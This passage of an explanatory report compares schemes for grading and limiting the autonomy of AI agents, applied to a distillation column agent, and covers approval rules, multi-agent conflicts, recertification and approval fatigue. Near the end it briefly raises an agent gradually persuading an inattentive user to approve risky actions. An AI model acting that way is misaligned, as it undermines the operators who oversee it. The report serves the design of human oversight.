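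| Cheng and colleagues | Records, traceable decisions, rules for risky actions, frequent human approval | The same records and rules, with fewer approvals | An example email agent, with no production deployment |

Reavis replaces human checks with specific technical ones, as the nuclear regulators' argument requires. In the scheme from Cheng and colleagues, governance mostly stays constant while human involvement falls, so an agent's demonstrated reliability has to compensate for the reduced involvement. They don't say how many jobs an agent must complete, or with how few errors, before it moves up a stage, so a company could promote one after a single week of good results.

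### Two schemes applied to the column agent

The column agent pursues a goal, uses several tools and changes its plan, so it would be at C4 on ExxonMobil's scale. It needs approval to change a set point but can order maintenance by itself, which fits A3. Under TrustX, a reviewer might score it 1 each for scope of decisions, control over other agents and the risk from combining data, and 2 for each of the other nine properties. The total would be 21 and the average 1.75, which would put the agent in Tier 2. If the reviewer followed ExxonMobil's view that process commands are irreversible, the score for reversibility would rise to 3 and the agent would be in Tier 3.

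The table adds two other versions of the agent.

| Version | ExxonMobil | TrustX |
|---|---|---|
| Only advises; people enter set points and order maintenance | C4, A2 | Tier 2, or Tier 3 if it can read highly sensitive data |
| Changes set points with approval | C4, A3 | Tier 2, or Tier 3 if the changes count as irreversible |
| Changes the reflux alone by up to 3%, while an operator watches | C4, A3 if the limit counts as enough protection | Tier 2, or Tier 3 if the changes count as irreversible |

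The schemes differ most clearly on the adviser. ExxonMobil's levels give it a low permission because it can't act, but TrustX could still put it in the top tier because of the data it reads, such as a secret production recipe. If the agent's set-point changes seem too risky, ExxonMobil's reviewers would lower its permission, while TrustX would keep the permission unchanged and require outside validation and continuous monitoring.

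Neither scheme necessarily distinguishes the last two versions, although only the first of the two needs the operator's approval. A3 covers both approved actions and unapproved ones with suitable protection, and TrustX gives both versions a 2 for autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the reflux change would move from level 5 to level 7 if the agent reported it afterwards. A company using either new scheme should therefore also record which actions need approval.

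### When an agent's steps differ in risk

Several schemes set permission separately for each kind of action rather than assigning a single grade. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes an example at Dayos, a business software company. Before launching an agent to handle its internal IT requests, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

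For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and acts once the employee who made the request approves it. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no figures for how often the agent makes mistakes.

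The arrangement depends on the agent identifying each request correctly. "Access requests" are in the least restricted group and "permission modifications" are in the most restricted, although giving someone access often means changing their permissions. If the agent misreads a request, it could apply the wrong rules. Dayos could guard against this by denying the agent the passwords and tools it would need for security changes.

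Cheng and colleagues also attach rules to individual actions. A "hard" rule blocks an action or sends it to a person, for example when a payment exceeds a limit. A "soft" rule raises a warning, and a language model may then help decide whether to allow the action. Hard rules suit set-point limits better because engineers can check in advance what they will block.

Approving actions takes people's time, so a company also has to decide where it is worthwhile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing autonomy for each class of task by balancing expected harm against the cost of review. Suppose a review costs £5 of an operator's time, the agent is wrong once in 50 actions and the operator catches half the mistakes. Each review then has a 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 chance of preventing a mistake, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than £500. Reading a temperature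 would not need approval, but changing the reflux might. For accidents that could kill people, the company would also need the separate risk targets used in process safety.

### When several agents interact

ExxonMobil's reviewers grade a group of agents as one system, so they graded four C3 agents and their supervisor together as C4. TrustX gives a group the highest tier of any agent in it. Neither method covers the two columns that share a steam pipe unless somebody recognises that their agents form a group. If each agent may increase its steam by 10 tonnes an hour and the pipe can carry only 15 more, both could stay within their limits and together request 5 tonnes an hour too much. Even if the two were graded as a group, TrustX would put a pair of Tier 2 agents in Tier 2, which would not reveal the conflict.

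*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another, and withdrawing them along the whole chain if one agent behaves suspiciously. This would help when agents delegate to one another, but the column agents never communicate, so they need a limit on the total steam drawn from the pipe.

### When the model changes

A new model could raise the column agent's capability, but under ExxonMobil's scheme its permission would stay at A3 until people changed it. This is the main practical advantage of keeping the grades separate. However, a new model can be better at most tasks but worse at an important one without its capability grade changing.

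Feng and colleagues propose that a developer should have to renew an agent's certificate if a change to its model, instructions, tools or environment invalidates it. They would allow a quicker review for minor updates, but small edits can have large effects. In Rosenthal's simulated column, changing one line of instructions stopped the agent from abandoning its purity target. TrustX also calls for reassessment after changes, but its designers acknowledge that it doesn't capture gradual drift between assessments.

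A change in permission can also go unnoticed. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) object that developers bury decisions about delegation in prompts, tool definitions and software settings. They want a written policy that specifies what an agent may do, who oversees it and how people take back control. Engineers could then check each update against the policy.

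Other proposals would adjust permission continuously. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should rise and fall with current evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies this idea to each skill separately. An agent needs evidence of competence and a person's authorisation to gain authority, but the system automatically reduces its authority when its work gets worse.

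Automatic demotion works well only if mistakes are frequent enough to measure. Suppose an update doubles an agent's error rate from 1% to 2%, and the company demotes it after three errors in 100 jobs. The company would demote the worse agent only 32% of the time, and it would demote an unchanged agent 8% of the time. If the column agent did one such job a week, collecting 100 results would take almost two years. A plant would learn more quickly by running the new version on a large set of simulated faults before using it.

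### When approval becomes routine

Feng and colleagues list meaningless approval as an unsolved problem at L4. They also ask how to stop an agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how approval changes with experience among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action. New users used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

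Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers, who can often inspect and undo a change. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from a wider range of agents were irreversible, and almost half of all the sampled actions came from software engineering. Interrupting is less useful on a column where a mistake may take 40 minutes to show. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes either group of users caught.

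A user who switches on automatic approval also changes the agent's permission without changing its official grade. If a company has authorised the column agent to make only approved changes, its software should prevent operators from turning approval off. Reavis argues more generally that a written limit means little if the system can technically exceed it.

Locked settings don't make people read what they approve. IMDA advises companies to monitor how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can mean that nobody is checking or that the agent is usually right. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the operator catches 90% of those errors, the operator would reject only about 18 proposals in 1,000. Even if the operator rejects none, the agent may have made no mistakes in that period. Inserting deliberately wrong proposals in a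 simulator would help show whether operators are checking. If they miss too many, the company could reduce the agent's permission until they improve, much as *The Digital Apprentice* does when an agent's own work gets worse.
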